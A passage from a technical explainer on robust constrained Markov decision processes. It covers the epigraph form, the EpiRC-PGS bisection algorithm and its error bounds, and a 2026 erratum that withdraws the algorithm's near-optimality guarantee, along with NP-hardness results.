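This matters for the charging robot from the previous section, an RCMDP whose optimal return is 0.3 and whose dual value is 0.273. At a threshold of 0.273, minimizing the largest violation over the docking probability x gives about 0.008. This is positive, so the test correctly rejects the dual value. At a threshold of 0.3 the minimum is zero, and only the optimal x = 8/17 attains it.

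### The inner problem is still hard

Everything above assumes Δ⋆(b₀) is known. Computing it requires minimizing the largest violation over all policies, and the epigraph form does not make that problem convex.

In the robot example, the largest violation is not convex in the policy, even with only one action probability, x, to choose. At a threshold of 0.3, the largest violation is 0 at x = 0.47 and 0.245 at x = 1. If it were convex, it would be at most 0.123 halfway between those points, but it is 0.132. It still has a single valley, so descent on x finds the minimum, but it may not have a single valley in problems with more states.

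The inner problem is difficult even without constraints (N = 0). In that case, Δ(π, b₀) = J₀(π) − b₀, so minimizing it over π is the same as solving the RMDP, whatever the threshold b₀. Any suboptimal local minima of the RMDP, which can arise with two models, are therefore also local minima of the inner problem.

Kitamura and colleagues explain why the usual methods for RMDPs do not work on the inner problem. Subtracting the constant bₙ/H from the cost cₙ at every step lowers its return by exactly bₙ, because the discount weights sum to H. The inner problem is therefore an RMDP in which the opponent picks a model from U and one of N + 1 adjusted costs. Because the opponent must use the same cost in every state, the combined set of choices is not rectangular even if U is, so dynamic programming does not apply.

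The epigraph form avoids the conflicting gradients of the Lagrangian. Except at ties, Δ depends on only one return at a time, so there are no gradients to add up. This was the main reason to expect policy gradient methods to work on the inner problem, but they could still get stuck for other reasons.

### Putting a multiplier on the epigraph form

The two nested problems are also expensive, since each new threshold requires another policy optimization. For CMDPs, many algorithms avoid this kind of nesting by updating the policy and the multipliers together in a single loop. Kitamura and colleagues consider whether the same could work here. The epigraph form is itself a constrained problem, with b₀ as its objective and Δ⋆(b₀) ≤ 0 as its only constraint, so it too has a Lagrangian. Swapping the minimum and maximum gives what they call the "epigraph-Lagrange" formulation:

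L_epi = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ min over b₀ in [0, H] and over π of b₀ + λΔ(π, b₀) ]

The swap raises the question of strong duality again. Sion's theorem would guarantee equality if b₀ + λΔ⋆(b₀) were quasiconvex in b₀, meaning that it had a single valley. Δ⋆ never rises, so it is quasiconvex on its own, but adding the rising term b₀ can create several valleys. A convex Δ⋆ would rule them out, but Δ⋆ is a minimum over policies of functions that may not be convex in the policy, so it may not be convex in b₀. Kitamura and colleagues could not prove strong duality and left it for future research.

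A short calculation shows that it fails in general. Take one constraint, write v for its violation J₁(π) − b₁, and fix a policy and a multiplier λ of at least 1. The quantity to minimize over the threshold is

b₀ + λ max{ J₀(π) − b₀, v }

Below b₀ = J₀(π) − v, raising the threshold by 1 adds 1 and subtracts λ. Above that point it only adds 1. The minimum is therefore at b₀ = J₀(π) − v, where the value is

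J₀(π) + (λ − 1)v

This is the ordinary Lagrangian with multiplier λ − 1. If the threshold b₀ could be any real number, multipliers below 1 would be useless, because lowering b₀ would then reduce the sum without limit. So the epigraph-Lagrange value would equal the ordinary dual value L⋆ and have the same duality gap.

Restricting the threshold to the range from 0 to H can narrow the gap, because it excludes some of the thresholds that produce the low values. It need not close it. In the three-policy example, with thresholds from 0 upwards, the value rises from 5 to 5.5, still short of 6. It is attained at λ = 5.5, where b₀ + λΔ⋆(b₀) has three valleys:

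| Threshold | Policy that minimizes Δ | b₀ + 5.5 × Δ⋆(b₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 5.50 |
| 6.1 | C | 5.55 |
| 11 | B | 5.50 |

C again loses narrowly to a policy that breaks the limit and to one that costs too much.

The failure also occurs in the robot example, an actual RCMDP with a state-action rectangular set. At b₀ = 0, the largest violation is about 0.083 when the robot docks with probability 0.115. At b₀ = 0.657, it is −1/9 when the robot always tries to dock. For any λ, the inner minimum is therefore at most the smaller of 0.083λ and 0.657 − λ/9, which never exceeds 0.281. This is below the optimal return of 0.3, so a single-loop method built on this formulation would have a duality gap that the search over thresholds avoids.

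## How does bisection over the cost threshold work?

Kitamura and colleagues presented EpiRC-PGS (Epigraph Robust Constrained Policy Gradient Search), their algorithm based on the epigraph form, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It has two nested loops. For each trial threshold b₀ on the main cost, the inner loop looks for a policy that minimizes the largest violation Δ. The outer loop then raises or lowers b₀ depending on the sign of the minimized Δ.

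### Halving the range of thresholds

The outer loop maintains an interval from i to j in which J⋆ should lie. It starts with i = 0 and j = H, since no return falls outside that range, and repeats four steps K times:

1. Set b₀ to the midpoint of the interval, (i + j)/2.
2. Run the inner loop at b₀ to obtain a policy π.
3. Estimate the worst-case return of π for every cost and compute the estimated largest violation, Δ̂.
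4. If Δ̂ is positive, replace i with b₀. Otherwise, replace j with b₀.

After the last repetition, the algorithm runs the inner loop once more at threshold j and returns the resulting policy. In their conference slides, Kitamura and colleagues call a threshold too strict if its violation is positive and too loose otherwise.

The example with three policies that cannot be mixed illustrates the search. Policy A has a cost of 0 but exceeds the limit by 1, B has a cost of 10 and is under the limit by 1, and C has a cost of 6 and is under it by 0.1. Let H be 10, and suppose the inner loop always finds the best of the three.

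| Step | Interval | Threshold b₀ | Best policy | Δ⋆(b₀) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 5 | A or C | 1 | up |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | C | −0.1 | down |
| 3 | 5 to 7.5 | 6.25 | C | −0.1 | down |
| 4 | 5 to 6.25 | 5.625 | C | 0.375 | up |

Four steps narrow the interval to [5.625, 6.25], which contains the optimal value of 6. The final run at 6.25 returns C.

The final run uses the upper end of the interval because some policy is known to meet every limit there. Below J⋆, every policy breaks at least one limit, and the policy with the smallest violation may break an original constraint. At threshold 5, for example, A and C tie for the smallest violation.

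The search is slower than it has to be. When the inner loop finds C at threshold 7.5, this shows that J⋆ is at most 6, because C meets the limit at a cost of 6. EpiRC-PGS still sets j to 7.5. If it set j to the return of the policy it had just found, the interval would run from 5 to 6 after two steps.

If no policy meets the constraints, every test fails and j stays at H, which the loop never tests. The final policy's constraint violation then shows that something is wrong.

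### How accurate the answer is

Two errors can mislead the search. The estimate of each worst-case return may be off by up to ε_est, and the inner loop may return a policy whose largest violation is up to ε_opt above the smallest possible one. Theorem 3 of the paper states that the policy returned after K halvings is ε-optimal with

ε = 2(ε_opt + ε_est) + H/2ᴷ

The last term is the width of the final interval. With H = 100, ten halvings reduce it to 100/1024, or 0.098. If the target for the total error is 0.1, that leaves almost nothing for ε_opt and ε_est. Eleven halvings reduce the width to 0.049, so their sum can be at most about 0.025.

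Each extra halving of the search interval doubles the precision of the threshold and takes only one more run of the inner loop. A horizon ten times as long requires only three or four more runs. Trying evenly spaced thresholds at intervals of 0.1 would take about a thousand runs for H = 100.

The first term is meant to cover wrong results from the test in step 4 and imperfections in the final policy. However, the theorem is false as stated, because that test has no tolerance for error. One counterexample has one state and two actions. The first action has a main cost of 0.1 and the second 0.9, and both have a constraint cost of 0.5. If the limit is 0.5H, every policy meets it exactly, and the optimal return is 0.1H.

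Suppose the estimate of the constraint return is slightly too high. Δ̂ is then positive at every threshold, so they all fail and j stays at H. At that threshold, both actions have a largest violation of zero, so the inner loop may choose the second action, whose return is nine times the optimum. This can happen however small the estimation error is.

The published proof assumes that the optimal policy's largest violation at threshold b₀ is J⋆ − b₀. This is true for thresholds up to J⋆, but above J⋆ the largest violation stays at zero if the policy only just meets a constraint. The 2026 erratum does not mention this problem, which is separate from the one that led to the retraction.

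The theorem becomes correct if step 4 is changed slightly to reject a threshold only when Δ̂ exceeds ε_opt + ε_est. The proof then has two parts.

- **The threshold is close enough to J⋆.** At any b₀ of J⋆ or more, some policy has a largest violation of zero or less. The inner loop adds at most ε_opt to this and the estimate adds at most ε_est, so the threshold passes. Only thresholds below J⋆ can fail, which means that i never exceeds J⋆ and j never exceeds J⋆ + H/2ᴷ.
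- **The final policy nearly meets its limits.** If j has passed a test, the policy found there had an estimated violation of at most ε_opt + ε_est, and so a true violation of at most ε_opt + 2ε_est. The final run at j can do worse than that policy by at most ε_opt, which gives 2(ε_opt + ε_est). If j is still H, the violation is at most ε_opt, because some policy meets all the limits there.

The returned policy therefore exceeds each original limit by at most 2(ε_opt + ε_est), and its main return exceeds J⋆ by at most 2(ε_opt + ε_est) + H/2ᴷ, which is exactly the published bound.

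The original test causes only a small error if, at a slightly higher threshold, some policy satisfies all the limits with slack. For the driver who knows that p = 0.8 and has a toll limit of 2, Δ⋆ falls by about 0.65 for each unit the threshold rises above J⋆, so an error of 0.01 in Δ̂ moves the apparent optimum by about 0.015.

Even the repaired bound assumes that the inner loop comes close to the best policy at every threshold. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that theirs did but have withdrawn the claim. If the inner loop gets stuck at a poor policy, ε_opt can be large, which makes the bound of little use.

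A stuck inner loop can make the search reject a threshold that some policy meets, and this mistake is permanent because the search never returns to lower thresholds. With accurate estimates and the original test, however, the search accepts a threshold only when the inner loop has found a policy that meets it. That policy satisfies the constraints and has a known worst-case return, even if another policy has a lower one.

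### Following the largest violation

At a fixed threshold, the inner loop starts from any policy and repeats three steps T times:

1. Estimate the worst-case return Jₙ of the current policy for each of the N + 1 costs.
2. Find the cost for which Jₙ − bₙ is largest.
3. Compute a subgradient g of that worst-case return alone and update the policy with π ← Proj(π − αg).

It then returns the policy with the smallest estimated Δ among all those it visited.

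The policy in the toll problem is a single number, the probability x of taking the first turn. Suppose the outer loop is testing b₀ = 2.5, the learning rate α is 0.01, and the policy starts at x = 0.5. The middle columns show how far each return is above its limit.

| Update | x | Main return − 2.5 | Toll return − 2 | Next step lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.132 | 0.632 | toll |
| 1 | 0.474 | −0.057 | 0.493 | toll |
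| 2 | 0.447 | 0.018 | 0.355 | toll |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.093 | 0.216 | toll |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.078 | main cost |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.127 | 0.152 | toll |
| 6 | 0.383 | 0.202 | 0.014 | main cost |

At first, the toll has the larger violation, and each step lowers x by 0.026. By the fourth update, the main return has the larger violation, so the next step raises x by 0.014. After that, x oscillates around 0.406, where both violations equal 0.136, the smallest possible value of Δ at this threshold. This value is positive, so the threshold should fail, as it must when J⋆ is 2.71.

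The inner loop keeps its best policy rather than its last one because the updates move back and forth. In the table, the policy after update 5 has the smallest Δ, 0.152, while the last has 0.202. A smaller learning rate would bring the policy closer to the minimum but would require more updates.

Keeping the best policy also takes little memory, because the algorithm stores only one policy besides the current one, whereas a mixture requires storing all of them.

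With several models, each step uses the worst model for the cost that step lowers. For the charging robot, the worst model is q = 0.75 for the main return and q = 0.25 for the charging limit. The algorithm never adds the two gradients together.

The inner loop follows the gradient of only the return with the largest violation, so it can avoid getting stuck in Kitamura and colleagues' counterexample for the Lagrangian. In that example, always taking action a₂ is a poor policy, but the gradients of the main and constraint returns cancel out in state s₁. At γ = 0.9, the long-run main cost from s₁ is 9 for a₁ and 10 for a₂. If the main return has the largest violation, the inner loop therefore shifts some probability to a₁ in s₁. This makes it worthwhile to return to s₁ from s₂, so later steps also shift probability to a₁ in s₂.

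### Why dynamic programming cannot solve the inner problem

Dynamic programming cannot be used to find the best policy at each threshold, although it would be more reliable. The opponent must use the same adjusted cost, cₙ − bₙ/H, in every state, and a state-by-state method would let it switch costs between states.

In the toll problem, the driver knows the model, so the set of models has only one member and is rectangular. At b₀ = 5, the adjusted main cost is 0.5 on the jammed road and −0.5 everywhere else. The adjusted toll cost is 0.8 for the first turn and −0.2 everywhere else.

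Dynamic programming would take the larger of the two costs at each state and action, so the jam would cost 0.5, the first turn 0.8, and everything else −0.2. This combined cost is not in the set. The best policy under it never takes the first turn and has a total of 0.65, so the threshold of 5 would fail, even though the policy with x = 0.38 meets the toll limit with a main return of only 2.71.

The smallest threshold that passes this test is 6.72, about two and a half times J⋆ and far above 3.79, the highest main return of any policy. The error would remain with a rectangular set of several models, because it comes from the costs. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the same obstacle rules out natural policy gradient and convex optimization, two other methods designed for rectangular sets.

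The gradient method avoids the problem by computing the N + 1 worst-case returns one at a time and then comparing the totals. Each computation has a fixed cost, so it can still use dynamic programming if the set of models is rectangular.

### Computing returns and gradients

The inner loop requires a worst-case return and a subgradient for each cost. Separate procedures called evaluators supply them. Only the evaluators depend on the form of the uncertainty set U, so the two loops are the same for every set.

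For a finite set, the evaluator solves one system of linear equations for each model P:

Q = (I − γPΠ)⁻¹c

Here Q lists the long-run cost of every action in every state, c lists the immediate costs, I is the identity matrix, and Π averages over the policy's actions in the next state. The return is the average of Q over the starting states and the policy's first action. The evaluator selects the model with the largest return and solves a second system to find d(s), the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state under that model. The subgradient is H d(s) Q(s,a), the same formula as for a single known model.

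With a Kullback–Leibler (KL) set, the evaluator must first find the worst model. The exact method is the dynamic programming update, in which the number θ determines the worst distribution over next states. On each pass, the evaluator must search for θ separately at every state and action, which Kitamura and colleagues considered too slow in practice.

The evaluator uses a shortcut that Wenhao Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023. The opponent may choose any distribution p but incurs a penalty of C′ × KL(p‖P) for moving away from the nominal model P. The worst distribution then has the same form as before, but θ equals C′ everywhere, so the evaluator doesn't have to search for it. Once the values converge, the evaluator computes the return and subgradient under the resulting model, as in the finite case.

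The paper adapts a lemma stating that every penalty weight C′ has a radius that gives the same result. In general, no single radius works for every state and action. At the junction, the jam costs 1 more than the clear road. A weight of 2, the value used in the experiments, raises the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.29 for the first turn and from 0.8 to 0.87 for the second. These changes correspond to radii of 0.024 and 0.016. The implied radius also depends on V, and therefore on the policy, so the shortcut only approximates a fixed KL set.

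Efficient evaluators also exist for R-contamination sets and for sets defined by other distances from the nominal model, such as the L₁ or χ² distance.

The number of evaluations is roughly (N + 1) × K × T, which grows quickly. In the experiments with five models, each threshold took 10,000 policy updates, and each update required evaluating six costs under every model. That is 300,000 returns for a single threshold in a problem with seven states. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does not repeat the optimization for a series of thresholds.

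### Tests on small random problems

Kitamura and colleagues tested EpiRC-PGS on randomly generated problems with five constraints, in three settings:

| Setting | States | Actions | γ | Updates per threshold | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random models | 7 | 4 | 0.995 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| KL set around one model | 5 | 3 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| One known model (CMDP) | 7 | 4 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |

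The transition probabilities came from a distribution that puts most of the weight on very few next states. Each cost was 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, independently for every state and action. With seven states and four actions, each cost was therefore zero for only about three of the 28 state-action pairs, and these pairs usually differed between costs, so a policy that kept one cost low tended to incur the others. The limits were loose enough for at least one policy to meet them all.

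Kitamura and colleagues mainly compared their bisection method with a Lagrangian method that used the same inner step sizes and numbers of updates. They chose the Lagrangian method's multiplier step size, 0.01, from three candidates. They also evaluated policies formed by averaging the action probabilities of the policies it produced. For the CMDP, they added a version that averaged occupancy measures and computed the exact optimum by linear programming.

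In all three settings, EpiRC-PGS needed few outer steps to find a policy that met the constraints at a low main return, though each outer step includes a full run of the inner loop. In the CMDP, EpiRC-PGS and the averaged occupancy measures both came close to the linear programming optimum. As mentioned earlier, the averaged policies broke the constraints with five random models, and the Lagrangian method itself broke them with the KL set.

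The experiments do not confirm near-optimality in RCMDPs, although Kitamura and colleagues concluded that they do. Linear programming provides the true optimum only for the CMDP, which has no model uncertainty. In the other two settings, the plots compare the main return with that of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. Doing much better than this policy, or than a Lagrangian method that violates the constraints, does not show that a policy is near-optimal.

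The tests also average over only ten seeds, which could hide one poor run. Even ten successful runs would not rule out frequent failures. If the algorithm failed on a quarter of such problems, it would still succeed on all ten about 6 percent of the time. Random problems may also seldom contain the traps that a researcher can build on purpose, so success on them is weak evidence about the worst case.

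The tests show that the procedure can work on small problems when the evaluators have direct access to the models. They do not cover returns estimated from noisy samples or policies represented by neural networks.

The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting a stuck inner loop. For each new threshold, Kitamura and colleagues started from the policy found at the previous one, which saves time but means that if one run ends in a poor local minimum, the next begins there. They described tuning as straightforward because a large enough T and a small enough learning rate should make the inner loop near-optimal. That advice depended on the claim they later withdrew, since extra updates do not help a policy leave a local minimum. On problems with at most seven states, they could have run the inner loop from many random starting policies at each threshold and compared the violations, because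 different results would have revealed a local minimum.

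## Was the method proved to find near-optimal policies?

The method was not proved to find near-optimal policies. Kitamura and colleagues posted a proof in August 2024 and presented the paper at ICLR in 2025, but one step of the proof is wrong and the theorem that depends on it is false. On 24 April 2026, they added an erratum at the top of a new arXiv version, withdrawing Theorem 4 and conceding that "the main result of this paper, Corollary 1, is also incorrect".

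### What the paper claimed

Theorem 4 concerned descent at a fixed threshold b₀. It appeared to rule out that the inner loop comes to rest at a poor policy, by bounding how far any policy is from the best one:

Δ(π, b₀) − Δ⋆(b₀) ≤ D × H × max over π′ of Σ (π(s,a) − π′(s,a)) g(s,a)

The bound was supposed to hold for every subgradient g of Δ at π. The sum, taken over all states and actions, is how much Δ would drop between π and π′ if its slopes stayed at their values in g. The constant D is finite if every state has some chance of being the starting state.

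Descent can stop at a policy where, for some subgradient g, moving toward any other policy π′ gives no first-order decrease. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero. If the inequality holds, the left-hand side must also be zero, so the policy is the best one for that threshold. This property is called subgradient dominance.

The paper's other guarantees followed from it. Theorem 5 claimed that the inner loop gets within ε of Δ⋆ after a number of updates proportional to ε⁻⁴. Corollary 1 added the bisection and claimed that EpiRC-PGS finds an ε-optimal policy with about ε⁻⁴ worst-case evaluations. That figure was no use for planning a computation, because its constant factor grows with H¹⁴, which is 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.9. The claim mattered because it seemed to rule out traps and so make the inner loop a reliable test of each threshold. Kitamura and colleagues' abstract in the ICLR proceedings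 predates the erratum and presents EpiRC-PGS as the first algorithm with such a guarantee for RCMDPs, so the 2026 version is the one to rely on.

The bound is correct for one cost and one known model. If a policy in an ordinary MDP is not optimal, changing the action in some single state lowers the return. The gradient reflects this as long as the policy visits that state, which the condition on the starting state ensures. The theorem was a reasonable attempt to extend this argument to several costs and several models.

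### The false step

At a given policy, several pairs of a cost and a model may tie for the largest violation. Each pair has its own gradient, and the single-model bound applies to each of them. This part of the proof therefore correctly bounds the excess Δ − Δ⋆ by D × H times the smallest drop that any of these gradients predicts.

However, the subgradients at a tie also include the weighted averages of the tied gradients, which fill the convex hull, conv 𝒢, of their set 𝒢. Descent can stop when one of these averages predicts no drop, even if every gradient in 𝒢 predicts one. The next line of the proof, Equation (37), dismisses this possibility by asserting that the smallest predicted drop is the same over both sets:

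min over g in 𝒢 of [ max over π′ of the predicted drop ] = min over g in conv 𝒢 of [ max over π′ of the predicted drop ]

The erratum refutes this with a counterexample. Let y in Y = {−1, 1} stand for the gradient, x in X = [−1, 1] for the move, and xy for the predicted drop. For either y, the best move is x = y, which gives a product of 1, so the minimum over Y of the largest product is 1. The convex hull of Y is [−1, 1], which contains y = 0. The product is then 0 for every move, so the minimum over the hull is 0.

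The two-model junction has the same structure when the driver tosses a fair coin. The slope under each model alone predicts a drop of 2.37 for a switch to the turn that is better under that model, while the average of the two slopes predicts no drop. This is harmless at the junction because the fair coin is the best stationary policy there. The proof needed a reason why a policy with this structure should always be the best one, but no such reason exists.

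Kitamura and colleagues tried to derive the equality from two correct facts. Sion's theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped over the hull. For a fixed move, the predicted drop is linear in g, so its minimum over 𝒢 equals its minimum over the hull. They wrongly concluded that the subgradient with the smallest predicted drop over the hull must itself belong to 𝒢. In the numerical example, the swap gives the move x = 0, for which every y gives the same product. The values −1 and 1 therefore tie with y = 0, but 0 is still not in Y.

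This was the second failed proof of nearly the same statement. Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik published a version for RMDPs in 2023, and the 2024 paper presented its own proof as a correction of theirs. It was right that the 2023 proof fails. As Kitamura and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, that proof bounds a quantity that is never negative by one that is never positive. The theorem may still be true despite the failed proofs, and the erratum's numbers show only that one line is wrong.

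### A policy that descent cannot leave

The 2026 paper, which shares only one author, Toshinori Kitamura, with the earlier work, settles the question with an example. The example has three states, two actions, two models, no constraints and a discount factor of 0.9. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1. Each step in s₊ has cost 1, and each step in the other two states has cost 0.

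| State | Action | Next state under P₁ | Next state under P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₁ | a₂ | s₊ | s₁ |
| s₂ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₂ | a₂ | s₂ | s₊ |
| s₊ | either | s₂ | s₁ |

The second model is the first with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. A policy that always takes a₁ never enters s₊ after the start, so its return is 0.1 under both models. No policy can do better, because every policy incurs the cost of starting in s₊.

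A policy that always takes a₂ has a worst-case return of 0.505. Under P₁, if the agent starts in s₁, it passes through s₊ once and then stays in s₂ permanently, which adds 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Under P₂ the same happens with s₁ and s₂ swapped.

If the policy now switches to a₁ only in s₁, the return under P₁ falls to 0.1, which is an improvement. Under P₂, the process cycles through s₁, s₂ and s₊, and the return rises to 3.21. Switching only in s₂ gives the same two returns with the models exchanged.

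Small changes run into the same problem. If the policy takes a₁ in s₁ with a small probability x, the return under P₁ falls by about 0.04x, while the return under P₂ rises by about 7.3x. The second slope is so steep because, under P₂, "always a₂" settles in s₁ at no cost, and any chance of a₁ keeps pushing it out of there towards s₊. Changing both states at once only pays off near the far end:

| Probability of a₁ in both states | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
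|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 0.505 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 1.64 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

"Always a₂" is therefore a strict local minimum. Suppose descent starts there, where the two models tie, with a learning rate of 0.01. If the first step uses the gradient of P₁, it raises the probability of a₁ in s₁ to about 0.0002. P₂ is now the worst model, so the next step cancels that change and instead raises the probability of a₁ in s₂ to about 0.0002. Then P₁ is the worst model, and the cycle repeats. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for any small enough learning rate α, no action probability ever moves more than 3α from its starting value.

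The false equation fails here. Each model's own gradient predicts a drop of about 0.04, but the average of the two gradients predicts none. With no constraints, Δ is the worst-case return minus the threshold. At "always a₂", using that average, the left-hand side of the bound in Theorem 4 is 0.405 and the right-hand side is 0, so the theorem itself is false.

In a problem this small, a few random restarts would probably be enough to find the optimum, because descent reaches it from any start close enough to "always a₁". The example doesn't show whether restarts, or a more sophisticated algorithm, could work in general.

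### Why a better algorithm cannot restore the guarantee

Computing worst-case returns is NP-hard for arbitrary uncertainty sets. The 2024 paper avoided this problem by assuming an efficient evaluator, which exists for any finite set of models. The 2026 paper shows that finding a near-optimal policy can still be NP-hard even with such an evaluator.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. Kitamura and colleagues translate each such list into an RMDP with one model per clause. Under the model for clause m, the process runs as follows:

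1. From the start, it moves to a state that belongs to clause m.
2. There the policy picks one of the clause's three terms and moves to the state of the variable in that term.
3. At the variable's state, the policy chooses true or false. If the choice makes the term true, the process moves to a state that is free for ever. If not, it moves to a state that costs 1 at every step for ever.

All the models share the variable states, and a stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, not the clause that led to it. The policy therefore uses the same probabilities for x₂ in every clause that contains x₂, so its choices at the variable states define an assignment, possibly a randomized one.

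If some assignment satisfies every clause, the policy can follow it and pick a true term in each clause, so its return is 0 under every model. If no such assignment exists, replacing each randomized choice with its more likely value gives an assignment that fails at least one clause. Under that clause's model, every term the policy can pick leads to the costly state with probability at least 1/2. The process reaches that state at step 3, so the worst-case return is at least 0.5γ³/(1−γ), or 3.65 at γ = 0.9.

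The optimal return is thus either 0 or at least 3.65. An algorithm that quickly found a policy with a return less than 3.65 from the optimum would also solve 3-SAT quickly, because computing that policy's return would show which case applies. Such an algorithm can exist only if P = NP, which almost no one in the field expects. This also rules out descent with any reasonable number of restarts, since each descent step takes little computation here.

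The construction relies on policies having no memory. A policy that remembered the clause could set the variable to satisfy it, and would have a return of 0 for every list of clauses. The hardness result therefore applies to the search for stationary policies, which is what EpiRC-PGS does.

A rectangular uncertainty set makes an RMDP with a single cost tractable, but not one with several costs. In the second construction, the models differ only in the first move, where the opponent chooses the next clause separately for each action, so the set is state-action rectangular. Each clause now has its own cost function. At γ = 0.9, the cost for clause m adds up to at least 9.09 from that clause's state and at most 9 from any other, so the opponent maximizes that cost by always sending the process to clause m. The policy again needs one set of choices that suits every clause. If the list is satisfiable,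 a policy can bring the largest of its worst-case returns down to 8.18. Otherwise, the largest stays at 8.55 or more.

| Setting | Hard for every ε below | At γ = 0.9 (H = 10) | At γ = 0.99 (H = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set of models, one cost | 0.5γ³/(1−γ) | 3.65 | 48.5 |
| State-action rectangular set, several costs | γ²/(2(2−γ)) | 0.37 | 0.49 |

With one cost and many models, even an answer that is wrong by a third of the possible range is hard to find. With a rectangular set, the proof shows hardness only for errors below about half a unit, which is a small fraction of the range when the horizon is long. The proof doesn't settle whether a coarser approximation is easy to find.

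The second construction also shows that deciding whether an RCMDP has any feasible policy is NP-hard. If each clause's cost becomes a constraint with the limit γ/((2−γ)(1−γ)) ≈ 8.18 and the main cost is set to zero, some policy meets all the limits if and only if the list of clauses is satisfiable. The problem remains NP-hard when small violations are allowed, as in the definition of an ε-optimal policy, provided ε is below 0.37.

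Both constructions start in a single state, but Theorem 4 requires every state to be a possible starting state. Kitamura and colleagues note that giving the other states a small probability of being the starting state changes the returns only slightly, so the hardness persists for somewhat smaller ε.

These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every RCMDP with work that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, which is the guarantee stated in Corollary 1. The number of models or constraints grows in them, because each clause needs its own. The proofs do not show that a problem with a fixed number of constraints, say five, becomes intractable as the number of states grows. They also do not show that typical problems are hard, since 3-SAT has many easy instances.

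### What can go wrong with only two models

Li (2025) studied the case of exactly two models in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, five months before the erratum. Problems with many models were already known to be hard, and Li traces one such result to Yann Le Tallec's 2007 doctoral thesis. But those proofs require a growing number of models, so they do not show whether the problem is hard with only two.

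Li's first result uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each stage, the decision maker takes action 0 or action 1 for the next number on the list. The number counts as a cost under the first model if the action is 0, and under the second model if it is 1. A deterministic policy, which never randomizes, therefore sorts the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case return is the larger sum. For the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2, the best such policy groups 5 with 2 and 4 with 3, for a return of 7. In general, deciding whether an equal split exists is NP-complete, so finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

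A policy that flips a fair coin at every stage achieves half the total without any search, so this argument does not apply to randomized policies. It also concerns only the exact optimum. Neither paper settles whether it is hard to approximate the best randomized policy with two models.

For randomized policies, Li instead constructed a strict local minimum that is not optimal. In this example, the decision maker makes two choices in a row, and costs range from −1 to 1. If the first choice is always action 0, the best achievable worst-case return is 0. As the probability of action 1 rises, that value climbs to 1/3 and then falls to −1, so a descent method starting from the first policy would have to increase the return before it could reach the lower values. Li's problems have a fixed number of stages, but adding a final state in which nothing more happens turns them into discounted problems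 of the kind that EpiRC-PGS addresses. Two groups thus reached the same conclusion with different examples, each using at most two models.

### Which results survive

The erratum mentions only Theorem 4 and Corollary 1, but Theorem 5 also fails. Its proof uses Theorem 4, and the three-state example is a counterexample to it because an inner loop that starts at "always a₂" never gets near the optimum.

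| Result in the 2024 paper | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Descent on the Lagrangian can get stuck | Holds |
| Theorem 2 | The smallest passing threshold is J⋆ | Holds |
| Lemma 2 | Δ⋆ never rises as the threshold grows | Holds |
| Lemma 3 | Formula for the subgradients of Δ | Holds |
| Theorem 3 | The bisection is accurate if the inner loop is | Holds only with a tolerance in the test |
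| Theorem 4 | Every stationary policy minimizes Δ | False |
| Theorem 5 | The inner loop comes within ε of Δ⋆ | False |
| Corollary 1 | EpiRC-PGS finds an ε-optimal policy | False |

A weaker guarantee for the inner loop still holds. After T updates with a suitable learning rate, at least one of the policies it has visited is close to a nearly stationary one, and the remaining slope shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). This does not guarantee that the policy is near-optimal, except in special cases such as a single known model.

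Descent on Δ can get trapped too, which makes Theorem 1 a much weaker argument for the epigraph form. The form's remaining advantage is that it has no duality gap.

### What a bisection test still tells us

The test answers "yes" when it finds a policy π with Δ(π, b₀) ≤ 0. That answer is still valid if π came from a stuck inner loop or a lucky guess, because π is feasible and so J⋆ ≤ J₀(π) ≤ b₀. If the evaluators may be off by up to ε_est, an estimated violation of −ε_est or less guarantees this.

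A "no" no longer rules out a policy that meets the threshold, because the inner loop may have got stuck before finding one. The original guarantee would have excluded this, up to a small error.

In the three-state example, suppose the inner loop starts at "always a₂" and, as in the 2024 experiments, begins each new threshold from the policy it found at the last one. The return then stays at about 0.505 throughout the search.

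| Step | Threshold b₀ | Δ at "always a₂" | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4.50 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −2.00 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0 to 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −0.12 | 0 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.19 | 0.313 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.04 | 0.469 to 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.547 | −0.04 | 0.469 to 0.547 |

The true optimum of 0.1 dropped out of the interval at step 5, and further steps converge on 0.505. After seven steps the interval is only 0.08 wide, but its width no longer measures the error because the lower end is not a valid lower bound on J⋆. The upper end is still a valid upper bound.

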